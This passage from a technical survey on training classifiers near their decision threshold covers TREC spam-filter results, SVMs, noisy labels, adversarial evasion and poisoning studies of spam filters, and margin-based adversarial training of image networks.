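All four entries beat the median on every collection, but we can't tell how much the band contributed, because none of them trained only on errors to provide a baseline. The entries also differed in how they combined the evidence and how much of each message they read, with OSBF reading up to 500,000 characters and OSB up to 4,096. The two OSB entries used the same band and differed only in whether they counted repeated pairs.

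OSBF also had a serious bug in the step that combines probabilities. *OSBF-Lua* (Assis, 2007) lists a result of 0.019 for the TREC 2005 version on the public collection, from an extra evaluation by Cormack. The official result was 0.169. If fixing the bug accounts for the difference, the fix probably mattered far more than most changes in thickness would.

The track did compare training on error with training on everything. The organisers ran DSPAM, an open-source filter, in both modes:

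| Collection | Genuine mail blocked: errors only / everything | Spam missed: errors only / everything | (1-ROCA)%: errors only / everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1.04% / 0.26% | 0.99% / 1.79% | 0.773 / 0.827 |
| Mr. X | 1.94% / 1.85% | 0.59% / 0.53% | 1.109 / 0.942 |
| S. B. | 0.05% / 0.00% | 30.97% / 44.26% | 14.149 / 21.428 |
| T. M. | 0.40% / 0.17% | 5.78% / 9.32% | 2.626 / 4.263 |

Training on errors ranked messages better on three of the four collections but blocked more genuine mail on all four. Leaving out the easy messages therefore didn't generally hurt the ranking, but it seems to have moved scores relative to the threshold, which matters to an operator who keeps the same threshold. None of the DSPAM runs used thick-threshold training, so we don't know whether it would have combined the advantages of both modes.

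### Training again on the header

For TREC 2006, Assis extended thick-threshold training, which he calls "train on or near error". Some messages stay close to the threshold even after the filter has trained on them. His new filter, OSBF-Lua, keeps training on such a message, but uses only its header, which contains information such as the sender's address. The procedure is:

1. The filter trains on the whole message if it misclassified it or if the score was near the threshold.
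2. It calculates the message's new score.
3. It trains again on the header alone as long as the new score is still near the threshold, the last round changed the score by less than a set amount, and the number of repetitions is below a set maximum.

Suppose the filter trains until a genuine newsletter scores at least 10 on the correct side, and the first round brings it only to 3. Repeated training on the header might raise the score to 5, then 8, then 11, at which point training stops. The next issue probably has different text but a similar header, so it starts with a better score. Assis compares the effect to an automatic whitelist or blacklist with many gradations between the two.

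The second and third limits are meant to prevent over-training, which Assis warns would lead to poorly calibrated scores. Each repetition strengthens the same header features, so without a limit, repeated training on a single message could give every later message from its sender an extreme score. He found suitable limits by experiment.

On the public TREC 2005 collection, (1-ROCA)% fell from 0.019 for the 2005 version to 0.010 for the version with header training. An intermediate version with ordinary thick-threshold training had already reached 0.016 because of better tuning of the factor that plays down uninformative word pairs. Header training therefore accounts for at most the fall from 0.016 to 0.010, about two thirds of the total improvement.

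Even that figure may be too favourable. Cormack (2006) notes in *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* that the organisers had given participants this collection to develop their filters on, so Assis may have chosen his limits on the same messages. The altered spam headers are another concern, because a filter that trains repeatedly on headers could exploit any traces of the alterations. The organisers searched for such traces and removed a handful. Reassuringly, Assis's filter was also among the leaders on new collections in 2006, including two private ones.

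Assis also claims that header training produces better-calibrated scores, but his evidence is the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores and doesn't measure calibration. Doubling every pR score would leave the AUC unchanged but make the stated probabilities much more extreme.

### A classifier that hardly needed the band

Sculley and Wachman (2007) isolated the width of the band much more cleanly in *Relaxed Online SVMs for Spam Filtering*. A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier that balances a wide margin against errors on the training data. With labels $y_i$ of +1 for spam and −1 for genuine mail, it chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

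$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i, \qquad \xi_i = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_i(w\cdot x_i + b)\bigr).$$

The first term favours a wide margin. The second penalises every message that scores less than 1 on the correct side, and a larger $C$ gives this penalty more weight. A message that scores more than 1 on the correct side adds no penalty, so including it wouldn't change the solution. An SVM that learns from a stream of mail can therefore skip such messages and retrain only when $y(w\cdot x + b)$ is below 1. This is thick-threshold training, but here the rule follows from the function the SVM minimises.

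Retraining is slow, so Sculley and Wachman relaxed the rule and retrained only when the filter misclassified a message or put it on the correct side of the threshold by less than some value $M$ between 0 and 1. At $M = 0$ the filter retrains only on errors. They varied $M$ in steps of 0.1 on the public collections from TREC 2005 and 2006 while holding the other settings fixed. Values above 0.7 performed about as well as 1. Lower values did slightly worse but took less computing time, and they judged that even $M = 0$ did not significantly reduce performance.

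This seems to conflict with Assis's results, in which training only on errors produced two to four times as many errors as a thickness of 10. The probable explanation is that the SVM can learn from the same message more than once. Whenever it retrains, it uses up to 10,000 recent messages, including those it classified correctly, and penalises all that are too close to the threshold. A close call can therefore shape the SVM even if it doesn't trigger retraining, whereas in OSBF or Winnow a close call that the filter skips has no effect.

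The final version combined three shortcuts: it set $M = 0.8$, trained on only the last 10,000 messages, and made a single pass through them each time it retrained.

| Collection | Full SVM, (1-ROCA)% | Relaxed SVM, (1-ROCA)% | Full SVM, CPU seconds | Relaxed SVM, CPU seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2005 public | 0.0084 | 0.0090 | 242,160 | 24,720 |
| TREC 2006 public English | 0.0232 | 0.0240 | 87,519 | 18,541 |

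The relaxed SVM needed five to ten times less computation than the full SVM and performed almost as well. Sculley and Wachman chose its settings because they gave comparable results on these tasks, which partly explains why the loss in performance was small. On the TREC 2005 collection, both versions did about as well as OSBF-Lua, which scored 0.010 with a quite different method.

They also found that spam filtering worked best with a high $C$, which prioritizes fitting the training messages over widening the margin. They suggest that some telling features are rare, for instance because spammers misspell words, and that a classifier trained for a wide margin could ignore them. If so, a wide margin helps spam filtering less than one might expect from the perceptron theory, at least when the labels are accurate.

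### Training for a low false positive rate

A band around the training threshold may be in the wrong place if the operator later raises the threshold to protect genuine mail. Yih, Goodman and Hulten addressed this problem in *Learning at Low False Positive Rates* (2006). Their two-stage method works as follows:

1. Split the training messages into ten parts, and score each part with a classifier trained on the other nine.
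2. Discard every message whose score is below a low cut-off.
3. Train a second classifier on the messages that remain.
4. In use, score each message with a first classifier trained on all the data. If the score is below the cut-off, keep it. Otherwise, use the second classifier's score.

The split in step 1 is necessary because the classifiers make almost no mistakes on their own training data, so testing them on it would not reveal the hard messages.

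The two-stage method discards genuine mail that is easy to recognise and spam that looks so innocent that no acceptable threshold would catch it. Training on error includes this spam, since it learns from every missed message. The two-stage method keeps spam that the first classifier caught easily, which thick-threshold training would skip.

Yih and colleagues compared word weights between the stages. The first classifier treated "unsubscribe" and "click" as signs of spam because personal mail rarely contains them. Once the easy personal mail was removed, many of the remaining genuine messages were newsletters that also contained these words, so the second classifier gave them less weight.

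They trained on 765,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled between July and November 2005, and tested on 150,000 from the first half of December. They also tried counting each genuine message ten times in training, alone and together with the two-stage method. The table shows how much less spam the filters missed than ordinary training at the same false positive rate:

| Method | Logistic regression | Naive Bayes |
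|---|---|---|
| Genuine mail counted ten times | about 18% | about 10% |
| Two-stage | about 18% | about 25% |
| Both | just over 20% | up to 40% |

At false positive rates below 6%, the combination was no better than the two-stage method alone. The substantial gains on later mail from a real service suggest that choosing training examples with the operating threshold in mind helps. But the two-stage method concentrates on everything above a low cut-off, so this doesn't show that a narrow band on both sides of the operating threshold would work as well.

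### The cost in labels

In Assis's tests and at TREC 2005, the filter received the correct label for every message, whether or not it trained on that message. A deployed filter has to rely on its users for labels. Cormack notes in his survey that users may report spam they find in the inbox but search the spam folder irregularly or never. They have even less reason to confirm correct classifications, but thick-threshold training needs those confirmations for messages that score near the threshold.

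Yerazunis saw this as the main obstacle for ordinary users. In his reply to Assis, he worried about "the cognitive load of a third category" and about fitting it into simple mail programs. By Assis's figures, if the mail program asked about every message within 10 pR of the threshold, OSBF's users would check at most about one message in 30 by the end of the run, and OSB's users at most one in 13. They would check more early on.

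The program could instead treat a decision as correct unless the user objects. This saves effort but is risky near the threshold. If a genuine message narrowly lands in the spam folder and the user doesn't notice, the filter would train on it as spam, making the same mistake more likely.

Labels also arrive late. In 2006 the TREC organisers repeated their tests with labels delayed by an average of 500 to 1,000 messages, and with a few exceptions the filters did worse.

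### Wrong and disputed labels

When a user mislabels a message that the filter judged correctly, the filter appears to have made an error, so thick-threshold training always uses the message. If the filter makes the same mistake as the user, the wrong label appears to confirm the filter's judgment, and the filter trains on the message when its score is near the threshold. Header training could make the damage worse, because the filter may train several times on the header of a single mislabelled message.

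Even a fairly diligent user can leave many messages wrongly labelled. Mr. X had reported his filter's mistakes as he noticed them, but Cormack and Lynam found that 421 spam messages in the Mr. X collection were still labelled "genuine". Because the collection had only about 9,000 genuine messages, a perfect filter measured against the uncorrected labels would appear to block about 4.5% of genuine mail. Yih and colleagues had a similar problem with the Hotmail data. They report that most of the apparent false positives at rates of 3% or below were labelling errors, so the labels were least reliable in the range that mattered most to them.

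Recipients can disagree about whether a message is spam without any of them making a mistake. Yih and colleagues found identical messages that 20%, 50% or 80% of recipients had labelled as spam. They often couldn't tell whether some users had made a mistake or had signed up for the same newsletter that others received uninvited. In *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (2007), they call messages that could reasonably count as either spam or good "gray mail". Thick-threshold training can't settle these borderline cases. If half the recipients of a newsletter label it spam and the other half label it good, the labels push its score in opposite directions. The score may then stay near the threshold, so that repeated copies keep triggering updates without improving the filter.

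The gray mail paper tested four ways of detecting messages that could reasonably be labeled either spam or legitimate. The most reliable detectors were trained on mass mailings that had received conflicting labels. In preliminary experiments, even an imperfect detector consistently improved an ordinary spam filter. This approach uses disagreement between labels as information about the message, which a filter loses if it trains on whichever label arrives.

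Sculley and Cormack (2008) tested the effect of wrong labels in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*. They found that noisy feedback could harm or even break filters that performed almost perfectly with accurate labels. Their remedies worked when every label had the same chance of being wrong, but the natural errors of human users remained difficult to handle. A plausible reason is that random errors partly cancel out across similar messages, whereas people tend to repeat the same mistake on the same kind of message, and the filter learns it.

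In a follow-up, *Going Mini*, Sculley and Cormack (2009) trained classifiers on labels from volunteers and from paid online workers. The labels were wrong for 4%, 5% and 16% of the training messages in three collections. With accurate labels, classifiers that used all the available features, potentially millions, did extremely well. With the human labels, several filters limited to at most 64 features beat a full-sized SVM on two of the three collections, and came close to full-sized logistic regression. Sculley and Cormack think the small filters were less affected by the wrong labels because they had less capacity to memorise them.

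The SVM's weakness also fits the concern about selective training. Its solution depends only on messages that are misclassified or close to the threshold, so a wrong label on an otherwise easy message can strongly influence it. Logistic regression uses every message to some extent. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two classifiers differ in other ways and Sculley and Cormack trained each one once on a fixed set of messages. They therefore didn't test whether a wider band would have diluted the wrong labels in a filter that learns as mail arrives.

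## Spammers who adapt, 2004 to 2014

The experiments described so far replayed recorded mail, so the senders could not respond to the filter being tested. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) studied what happens when senders do respond. In that case, improving the filter also changes the spam it will face next.

### The cheapest disguise

Dalvi and colleagues treat spam filtering as a game between a filter and a sender. Their filter uses naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word to get the log odds that a message is spam. It blocks the message if this score is above a threshold. The gap is the amount by which the score exceeds the threshold.

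The sender earns an amount $B$ for each spam message that gets through and pays for every change to it. Suppose change $i$ costs $c_i$ and lowers the score by $g_i$. The sender looks for the set of changes $S$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i\in S} c_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in S} g_i \ge \text{gap}.$$

If the lowest-cost set of changes costs less than $B$, the sender uses it. Otherwise the sender leaves the message unchanged, and the filter blocks it. Finding the exact minimum is hard in general, but rounding the scores makes it fast. If the sender can only add words, and every word has the same cost, the sender starts with the words that most strongly indicate legitimate mail.

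Each change uses up part of the sender's budget, so the sender has no reason to go further than necessary, and disguised spam should collect just below the threshold. Spam that starts far above the threshold may be impossible to disguise. Dalvi and colleagues show that if $g_i/c_i$ is below $\text{gap}/B$ for every change, no disguise that works fits within the budget $B$. This is the best theoretical case for thick-threshold training against an adaptive attacker, because the method raises the scores of narrowly caught spam. But the method works only if $B$ is small enough and the update doesn't also make each change more effective.

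The filter's best reply is to assume that the sender follows this strategy and to work backwards. For each innocent-looking message $x'$, it asks which spam messages would have had $x'$ as their cheapest disguise, and adds up their probabilities:

$$P_A(x'\mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x\mid \text{spam}),$$

where $A(x)$ is what the sender actually sends in place of $x$. A message with just enough innocent words to get under the threshold then looks suspicious.

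Dalvi and colleagues tested this on a collection of 2,412 genuine messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The sender could add up to 20 words, add up to 200 characters' worth of words, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms. These are the results when blocking a genuine message counted as ten times worse than missing spam:

| Sender's method | Spam missed, ordinary filter | Spam missed, adjusted filter | Genuine mail blocked, ordinary / adjusted |
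|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | not tested | 2 / not tested |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 | 2 / 0 |
| Adding characters | 477 | 94 | 2 / 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 | 2 / 1 |

Adding twenty words to each spam message was enough to get all of them past the ordinary filter. The adjusted filter caught as much of this spam as the ordinary filter had caught before the words were added. It was less effective when words in the messages were replaced with synonyms.

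The adjusted filter also blocked less genuine mail, because its design is based on the assumption that spammers disguise every message they can. Under that assumption, a message that looks like plain, easily disguised spam must be genuine, and the formula, taken literally, gives it zero probability of being spam. A spammer who knew about the adjustment could therefore beat the filter by sending such spam undisguised.

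Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for many rounds, with the sender building a new model of the filter each time. The adjusted filter did better than an ordinary one in every round, but its performance kept alternating between two levels. When the sender padded spam with certain innocent words, the filter learned to associate them with spam, so the sender dropped them. The words then appeared mainly in genuine mail in the next filter's training data, which made them useful for padding again. This suggests that a filter should keep old attack messages in its training data even after the attack has stopped.

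### What one update costs the sender

The spam message with ten words from the earlier Winnow example shows how thick-threshold training changes the price of a disguise. The filter caught it narrowly, at 10.30 against a threshold of 10, and the update raised its score to 12.67. Suppose the sender can replace any word with an innocent one of weight 0.5, and starts with the heaviest:

| Words replaced | Score without the update | Score after the update |
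|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.30 | 12.67 |
| 1 | 9.65 | 11.75 |
| 2 | 9.00 | 10.84 |
| 3 | 8.50 | 10.11 |
| 4 | 8.00 | 9.38 |

The sender needs one replacement before the update and four after it. With padding, each added word raises the score by 0.5 and the threshold by 1, since the threshold equals the number of features, so the sender needs one extra word before the update and six after it.

The gap grew almost ninefold, from 0.30 to 2.67, but the number of replacements only quadrupled, partly because one replacement was more than enough at the start. The update also increased the weights of the heaviest words, so removing one of them now lowers the score by 0.91 instead of 0.65.

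How long does the advantage last? Assume that the filter learns the correct label whenever a disguised version gets through, and that the sender always has fresh words of weight 0.5 and knows the filter's weights. The total number of original words the sender has replaced by the end of each round is then:

| Round | Training on error | Thick-threshold training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
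| 3 | 6 | 8 |

Training on error makes the same update one round later, after the first disguise has succeeded. That delay could still matter a great deal if the sender uses each disguise for millions of messages.

The advantage is bigger if the sender doesn't know the weights and has to test each version on the live filter. After the first update, the version with three replacements scores 10.11, which is inside the band, so the filter trains on it and raises the weights again. The same happens after five and seven replacements. A sender who changes one word at a time has to replace nine of the ten words before a message gets through, compared with one word if the filter trains only on its errors.

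That result depends on the filter receiving a correct label for every blocked test message, and users rarely provide those labels. The sender could also test on a separate copy of the filter whose updates don't reach the original. The repeated updates also leave the last of the original words with a weight of 2.29, so the filter would be more likely to block genuine messages that contain it.

### Padding spam with innocent words

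Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the sender knows everything about the filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called this unrealistic and studied attackers who have to learn about a classifier. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, published the same year, they measured how many innocent words a spammer would need in practice to get past a filter.

Lowd and Meek trained two filters, one using naive Bayes and the other logistic regression, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004. They tested the filters on 10,000 messages from the first week of that month, with thresholds that blocked 10% of the mail labelled genuine. That is a very high rate, though they attribute some of it to wrong labels. At a rate of 5%, the filters were even easier to fool, presumably because with a higher threshold, spam doesn't have to lower its score as much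 to get through.

A spammer with no access to the filter has to guess which words it associates with legitimate mail. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained random words. Common English words worked, but in most cases the spammer would need to add about a thousand or more. The best guesses were words that appear much more often in ordinary English than in spam.

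A spammer who can send test messages and see what gets blocked does much better. The search works as follows:

1. Start with a genuine message that gets through and a spam message that doesn't. Turn the first into the second one word at a time until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by one word, so both are probably close to the threshold.
2. Add a dictionary word to the version that the filter only just blocks. If the new version gets through, the word is innocent.
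3. Repeat step 2 until the list is long enough.

A longer search also ranks the innocent words by testing each together with a word typical of spam, and keeps only those strong enough to outweigh it. The table shows how many words it takes to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets:

| How the spammer finds words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
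| Comparing ordinary English with spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Testing, any innocent words | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Testing, strongest words only | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Before the attack, logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but adding nine well-chosen words got blocked messages through half the time. The word it treated as the strongest sign of legitimate mail provided 63% of the change in score needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for the equivalent word in the naive Bayes filter.

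Whether the search is worthwhile depends on the scale of the operation. Lowd and Meek suggest that it would be reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to find a word list that gets 10 million messages through, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

Lowd and Meek were sceptical of having the filter answer at random near the threshold to disrupt the search, which relies on messages there. The spammer could tell from the inconsistent answers that a message is close to the threshold, and could average them out with more tests. The filter would also be making mistakes on purpose.

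### How far retraining helps

The only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective was frequent retraining. To test it, they took 5,000 messages and disguised the spam among them with words from the lists that the searches had produced. They added words one at a time, stopped as soon as the message got through, and sent the original if 100 words weren't enough. They added the 5,000 messages to the original training data, in multiple copies to give them more weight, and then attacked a separate set of 5,000 messages with the same lists. The table gives the change in the amount of spam blocked, compared with the original filter when nobody is attacking it:

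| Filter | Words used in the attack | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Any innocent words | −62.52% | +0.02% |
| Naive Bayes | Strongest only | −87.22% | +1.38% |
| Logistic regression | Any innocent words | −99.76% | +0.30% |
| Logistic regression | Strongest only | −99.94% | −0.15% |

Retraining undid the attack almost completely without reducing the amount of undisguised spam that the filters blocked. Most of the added spam was just on the wrong side of the threshold, because each message was disguised only until it got past the filter. Training on error would also use these messages, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding messages that the filter had narrowly classified correctly would have helped.

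The attacker in this experiment didn't adapt to the retrained filter. The second attack used the same 1,000-word lists as the first, and nobody searched for new words that the retrained filter scored as legitimate. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists. They also chose the number of copies that gave the best results on the test data, which makes the recovery look somewhat better than an operator should expect.

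Webb, Chitti and Pu (2006), in *An experimental evaluation of spam filter performance and robustness against attack*, report the same pattern on a larger scale, using about half a million spam messages and a similar number of genuine ones. An attack made their filters worse at recognising spam, but after retraining, the filters could identify the attack messages. By 2008 Webb no longer seems to have regarded retraining as a solution. In his thesis, *Automatic identification and removal of low quality online information* (Webb, 2008), he describes the two sides as entrenched in an arms race and looks for ways to escape it.

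### Making a disguise more expensive

Limiting how much any single word counts can make it harder for a few strong words to carry a message past a filter. Lowd and Meek tried this by training another logistic regression filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. Spammers then needed 60% to 100% more words and up to three times as many test messages, but the filter was still easier to fool than naive Bayes. Even smaller weights might have helped more, though with lower accuracy when nobody is attacking.

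This resembles the physicists' memory networks, where a cap on individual connections let the network tolerate more wrong bits. If no word can shift the score by more than $g$, a sender has to add at least $\text{gap}/g$ words. With Lowd and Meek's weights, the minimum for a typical blocked message is eight words with naive Bayes and two with the original logistic regression filter. Thick-threshold training raises the gap but puts no limit on $g$, and in the ten-word example it raised both. The two methods could be combined, but Sculley and Wachman found that spam filters did best when training gave priority to fitting the training messages, which suggests that small weights make a filter less accurate on ordinary mail.

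Webb's thesis proposes giving disproportionate weights to the features of spam and of genuine mail. If innocent words counted for less, spammers would presumably gain less by padding their messages with them. But those words would also do less to lower the spam scores of genuine mail, so some of it might score too high.

Another approach relies on features that spammers can't easily change. *Towards the Integration of Diverse Spam Filtering Techniques* (Pu, Webb and colleagues, 2006) describes a filter that checks the websites a message links to, on the grounds that spammers need working links to make money. In the game, this raises the cost $c_i$ of each change. Cormack similarly notes that all spam has to deliver something, such as an advert or bait for a fraud, and that this can help identify it. But he adds that the payload may be an obscure phrase that curious readers look up in a search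 engine, so a spammer doesn't always need a link. Pu and colleagues published no experimental results for their filter.

### Mail sent in order to be trained on

Senders can also attack a filter's training. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed how to do this to SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). SpamBayes estimates how strongly each word indicates spam by counting how often the word appears in spam and in genuine mail, and it sorts messages into genuine, spam and unsure.

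In the simplest version, the attacker sends messages that contain an entire dictionary. A careful user correctly labels them as spam, but training on them makes the filter count every word in them as stronger evidence of spam, including the words in the user's genuine mail. The attacker wants to block so much genuine mail that the user turns the filter off.

Nelson and colleagues started with 10,000 messages from the public TREC 2005 collection, half of them spam, and added 101 attack messages, about 1% of the total. When the attack messages contained the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups, the filter misclassified 36% of genuine messages. The percentage of messages understates the size of the attack, because at 2%, the attack messages contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail combined.

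A more targeted attack blocks one message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words that the bid is likely to include. Nelson and colleagues tried this on 20 randomly chosen messages, using a clean inbox of 5,000. When the attacker sent 300 messages and correctly guessed 30% of each target's words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets.

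These attacks assumed that the filter trains on every message. Nelson and colleagues suggest that training only on errors might not prevent the attacks, because an attacker may be able to write messages that do the damage and fool the current filter. They didn't test this idea or thick-threshold training.

In the ten-word example, the thick-threshold update also made the filter block a genuine message that shared eight words with the spam. An attacker who knew those eight words could cause this deliberately with a single message that the filter correctly blocks. A filter that trains only on errors would not learn from that message, so the attacker would have to send one that gets through. After the thick-threshold update, the attack message scores 12.67, which is outside the band, so identical copies do no further damage. A filter that trains on everything would keep learning from the copies.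 Thick-threshold training is therefore probably more vulnerable to this attack than training on errors, but less vulnerable than training on everything.

Nelson and colleagues propose checking each message before using it for training. Their method trains a small filter on 20 messages with and without the new one, compares the two versions on 50 others, and repeats this five times with different samples. If adding the new message clearly makes the filter worse, the operator leaves that message out. In preliminary tests, this caught every dictionary message and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the targeted attack, because that attack affects a message that hasn't arrived yet, so the harm may not show up in the samples.

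They also tried resetting the thresholds based on recent scores, reasoning that the attack raises the scores of both spam and genuine mail. This stopped the filter from classifying genuine mail as spam, but it then classified almost all spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training data.

Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a different idea, treating a word as neutral if an attacker could easily guess that it is in the user's vocabulary. The filter would then rely on names, projects and other words particular to the user. This wouldn't help much against a competitor who knows those words.

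It isn't clear how often spammers did any of this. In *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) compared the work of Nelson and colleagues to a report from 2004 and said he hadn't seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since. He suggested limiting the number of words the filter learns from any one message, which would at least make the dictionary attack much less efficient.

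### Steering what reviewers label

Near-threshold sampling also lets attackers influence which messages reviewers see. If a service receives 100,000 messages a day and has reviewers label the 1,000 closest to the threshold, an attacker who sends 5,000 pointless messages that score almost exactly at the threshold could use up nearly all of that day's reviews. The attacker can find such messages using only the classifier's yes-or-no decisions, as the first step of Lowd and Meek's search shows. Even if reviewers labeled every message correctly, the classifier would learn about little except the attacker's decoys.

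Attackers can also avoid review by scoring well below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a disguise lowers the scores of harmful messages to 0.1. Reviewers who look only near the threshold will never see these messages, so retraining on what they label is unlikely to fix the problem. A sender who changes each message as little as possible wouldn't go this far, but one who understands how the service picks messages for review might well add a few more words to do so.

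Mixing in random samples helps with both problems. If the service picks 200 of the 1,000 messages at random from all traffic, the 5,000 decoys would take up only about 10 of those 200 places. If the disguised messages scoring 0.1 make up 1% of traffic, reviewers have a chance of $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%, of seeing at least one on a given day. Random samples protect much less against rare attacks. At 0.1% of traffic, the daily chance falls to about 18%, so the disguise would work for five or six days on average before a reviewer saw one.

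## Neural networks trained by distance to the boundary, 2018 to 2022

In a linear spam filter, a message that scores far from the threshold is also far from the decision surface. This may not hold in a deep neural network, so the inputs that score closest to the threshold aren't necessarily the ones an attacker can flip most easily. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers developed several ways of training image classifiers by distance to the decision surface instead of by score. One of the best-known methods later lost its advantage when other researchers made a small change to the attack.

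### High scores a short step from the boundary

A linear classifier's score changes at the same rate everywhere, but a neural network computes its score through many layers, so the score can change slowly around one input and fast around another. If the score never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance, an input with a score margin of $m$ is at least $m/L$ from the boundary. In a deep network, $L$ can be so large that this minimum distance is close to zero.

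Most of the studies below used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, which researchers scale to between 0 and 1. Suppose that, near some photograph, raising one of these numbers by 1 would shift the score by 0.1 on average. An attacker who moves every number by 0.031, about 8 of the 255 brightness levels, can then shift the score by 3,072 × 0.031 × 0.1, or about 9.5. If the score is the log odds, this barely visible change would reverse a decision with a score of 9, which corresponds to a probability above 99.9%.

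Ding, Sharma and colleagues note in *MMA Training* (2018) that directly limiting $L$ everywhere tends to hurt accuracy, while limiting it only at the training inputs guarantees little about the points around them.

Adversarial training tries to secure the distance by searching for the worst small change to each input. With $L_\theta$ now standing for the loss, which is high when the network gives the right class a low probability, it chooses the network's weights $\theta$ to minimise

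$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L_\theta(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).$$

The search for the change $\delta_i$ usually relies on projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Add a little random noise to the image.
2. Work out, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and move it a small step in that direction.
3. If a value is now more than $\epsilon$ from the original, move it back to that limit.
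4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then train on the result with the original label.

Developers typically use between 7 and 20 repetitions, which multiplies the computation needed for training by roughly that number. The search covers even examples far from the boundary, so concentrating it on the examples that need it could save a lot of computation.

### Choosing the size of the change for each image

Standard adversarial training uses the same $\epsilon$ for all images. Ding and colleagues prove that this training raises a lower bound on an image's distance from the boundary if $\epsilon$ is smaller than that distance. If $\epsilon$ is larger, it raises only an upper bound, and the distance may shrink.

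Their alternative, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, minimises

$$\sum_{i\,\text{right}} \max\bigl(0,\; d_{\max}-d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\bigr) \;+\; \beta\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}} J_\theta(x_j,y_j),$$

where $d_\theta$ is the size of the smallest change that flips the decision, $J_\theta$ is an ordinary classification loss, and $\beta$ balances the two parts. The first sum has the same form as the penalty in a support vector machine, with distance in place of score. Correctly classified images further than $d_{\max}$ from the boundary add nothing to it, so $d_{\max}$ acts as a training band measured in input distance.

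To estimate the distance $d_\theta$, the method runs PGD and then searches along the direction PGD found for the point where the decision flips. Training on that point increases $d_\theta$. The final version also trains on the unaltered images. Without them, the loss became so flat around each image that PGD had trouble finding the nearest point where the decision flips.

The table gives the share of test images that each network classified correctly after the attack, which researchers call robust accuracy. The attack could change each colour value by the stated number of brightness levels:

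| Training method | No attack | 8 levels | 16 levels | 24 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed change of 8 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 1.56% |
| Fixed change of 24 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% | 9.69% |
| MMA, band of 12 | 88.59% | 43.42% | 11.45% | 1.43% |
| MMA, band of 32 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% | 4.77% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% | 3.57% |

TRADES is a form of adversarial training that learns from the unaltered images and penalises any difference between the network's outputs before and after an image is altered. It clearly outperformed MMA against small changes. MMA's main advantage was that it was less sensitive to its setting. Training with a fixed change of 24 left the network about as accurate as guessing among ten classes, while MMA worked even with a band of 32.

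But that band was so wide that it probably included nearly every training image the network classified correctly, since only 0.81% of test images withstood a change of 32 levels. The result is therefore better evidence for adjusting the change to each image than for ignoring the easy images.

Ding and colleagues also directly measured the straight-line distance to the boundary for 500 training images. After training with a fixed change, 37.8% of the images were still within 0.05 of the boundary, compared with 20.4% after MMA training.

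In *Feedback Learning for Improving the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Song, Wang and Li (2019) describe a procedure closer to retraining a deployed filter. They start with a trained network, pick some training images, and move each in random directions until its classification changes. For the 40 directions with the shortest distances, they create new examples at 1.5 to 2 times that distance, then retrain the network on these and the original data. They create more examples for classes whose images change classification easily. On CIFAR-10, 44.61% of the searches ended in the class "bird" and 0.02% in "horse", so the distance to the nearest boundary may depend heavily on which class is on the other side.

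### Giving more weight to images that are easy to flip

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, kept the size of the change to each image fixed but varied each image's weight in training. They argue that even large networks lack the capacity to fit the region around every image. As training goes on, more images withstand the attack, and these can outweigh the few that don't.

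Their method, GAIRAT, estimates an image's distance from the boundary by $\kappa$, the number of PGD steps it takes to make the network misclassify it. If the attack runs for $K$ steps, the image gets the weight

$$w=\frac{1+\tanh\bigl(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\bigr)}{2},$$

which the method then divides by the total for the batch. With $K=10$ and $\lambda=0$, as in the main experiment, an image that flips after 3 steps has a weight of 0.98 before this division. One that takes 5 steps has a weight of 0.5, and one that takes 7 has a weight of 0.02. Images that the network misclassifies without any attack have $\kappa=0$ and get practically full weight. GAIRAT is thus close to thick-threshold training with soft edges, since it learns from errors and close calls and almost ignores the rest. It treats all images equally for the first half of training, when the distances mean little.

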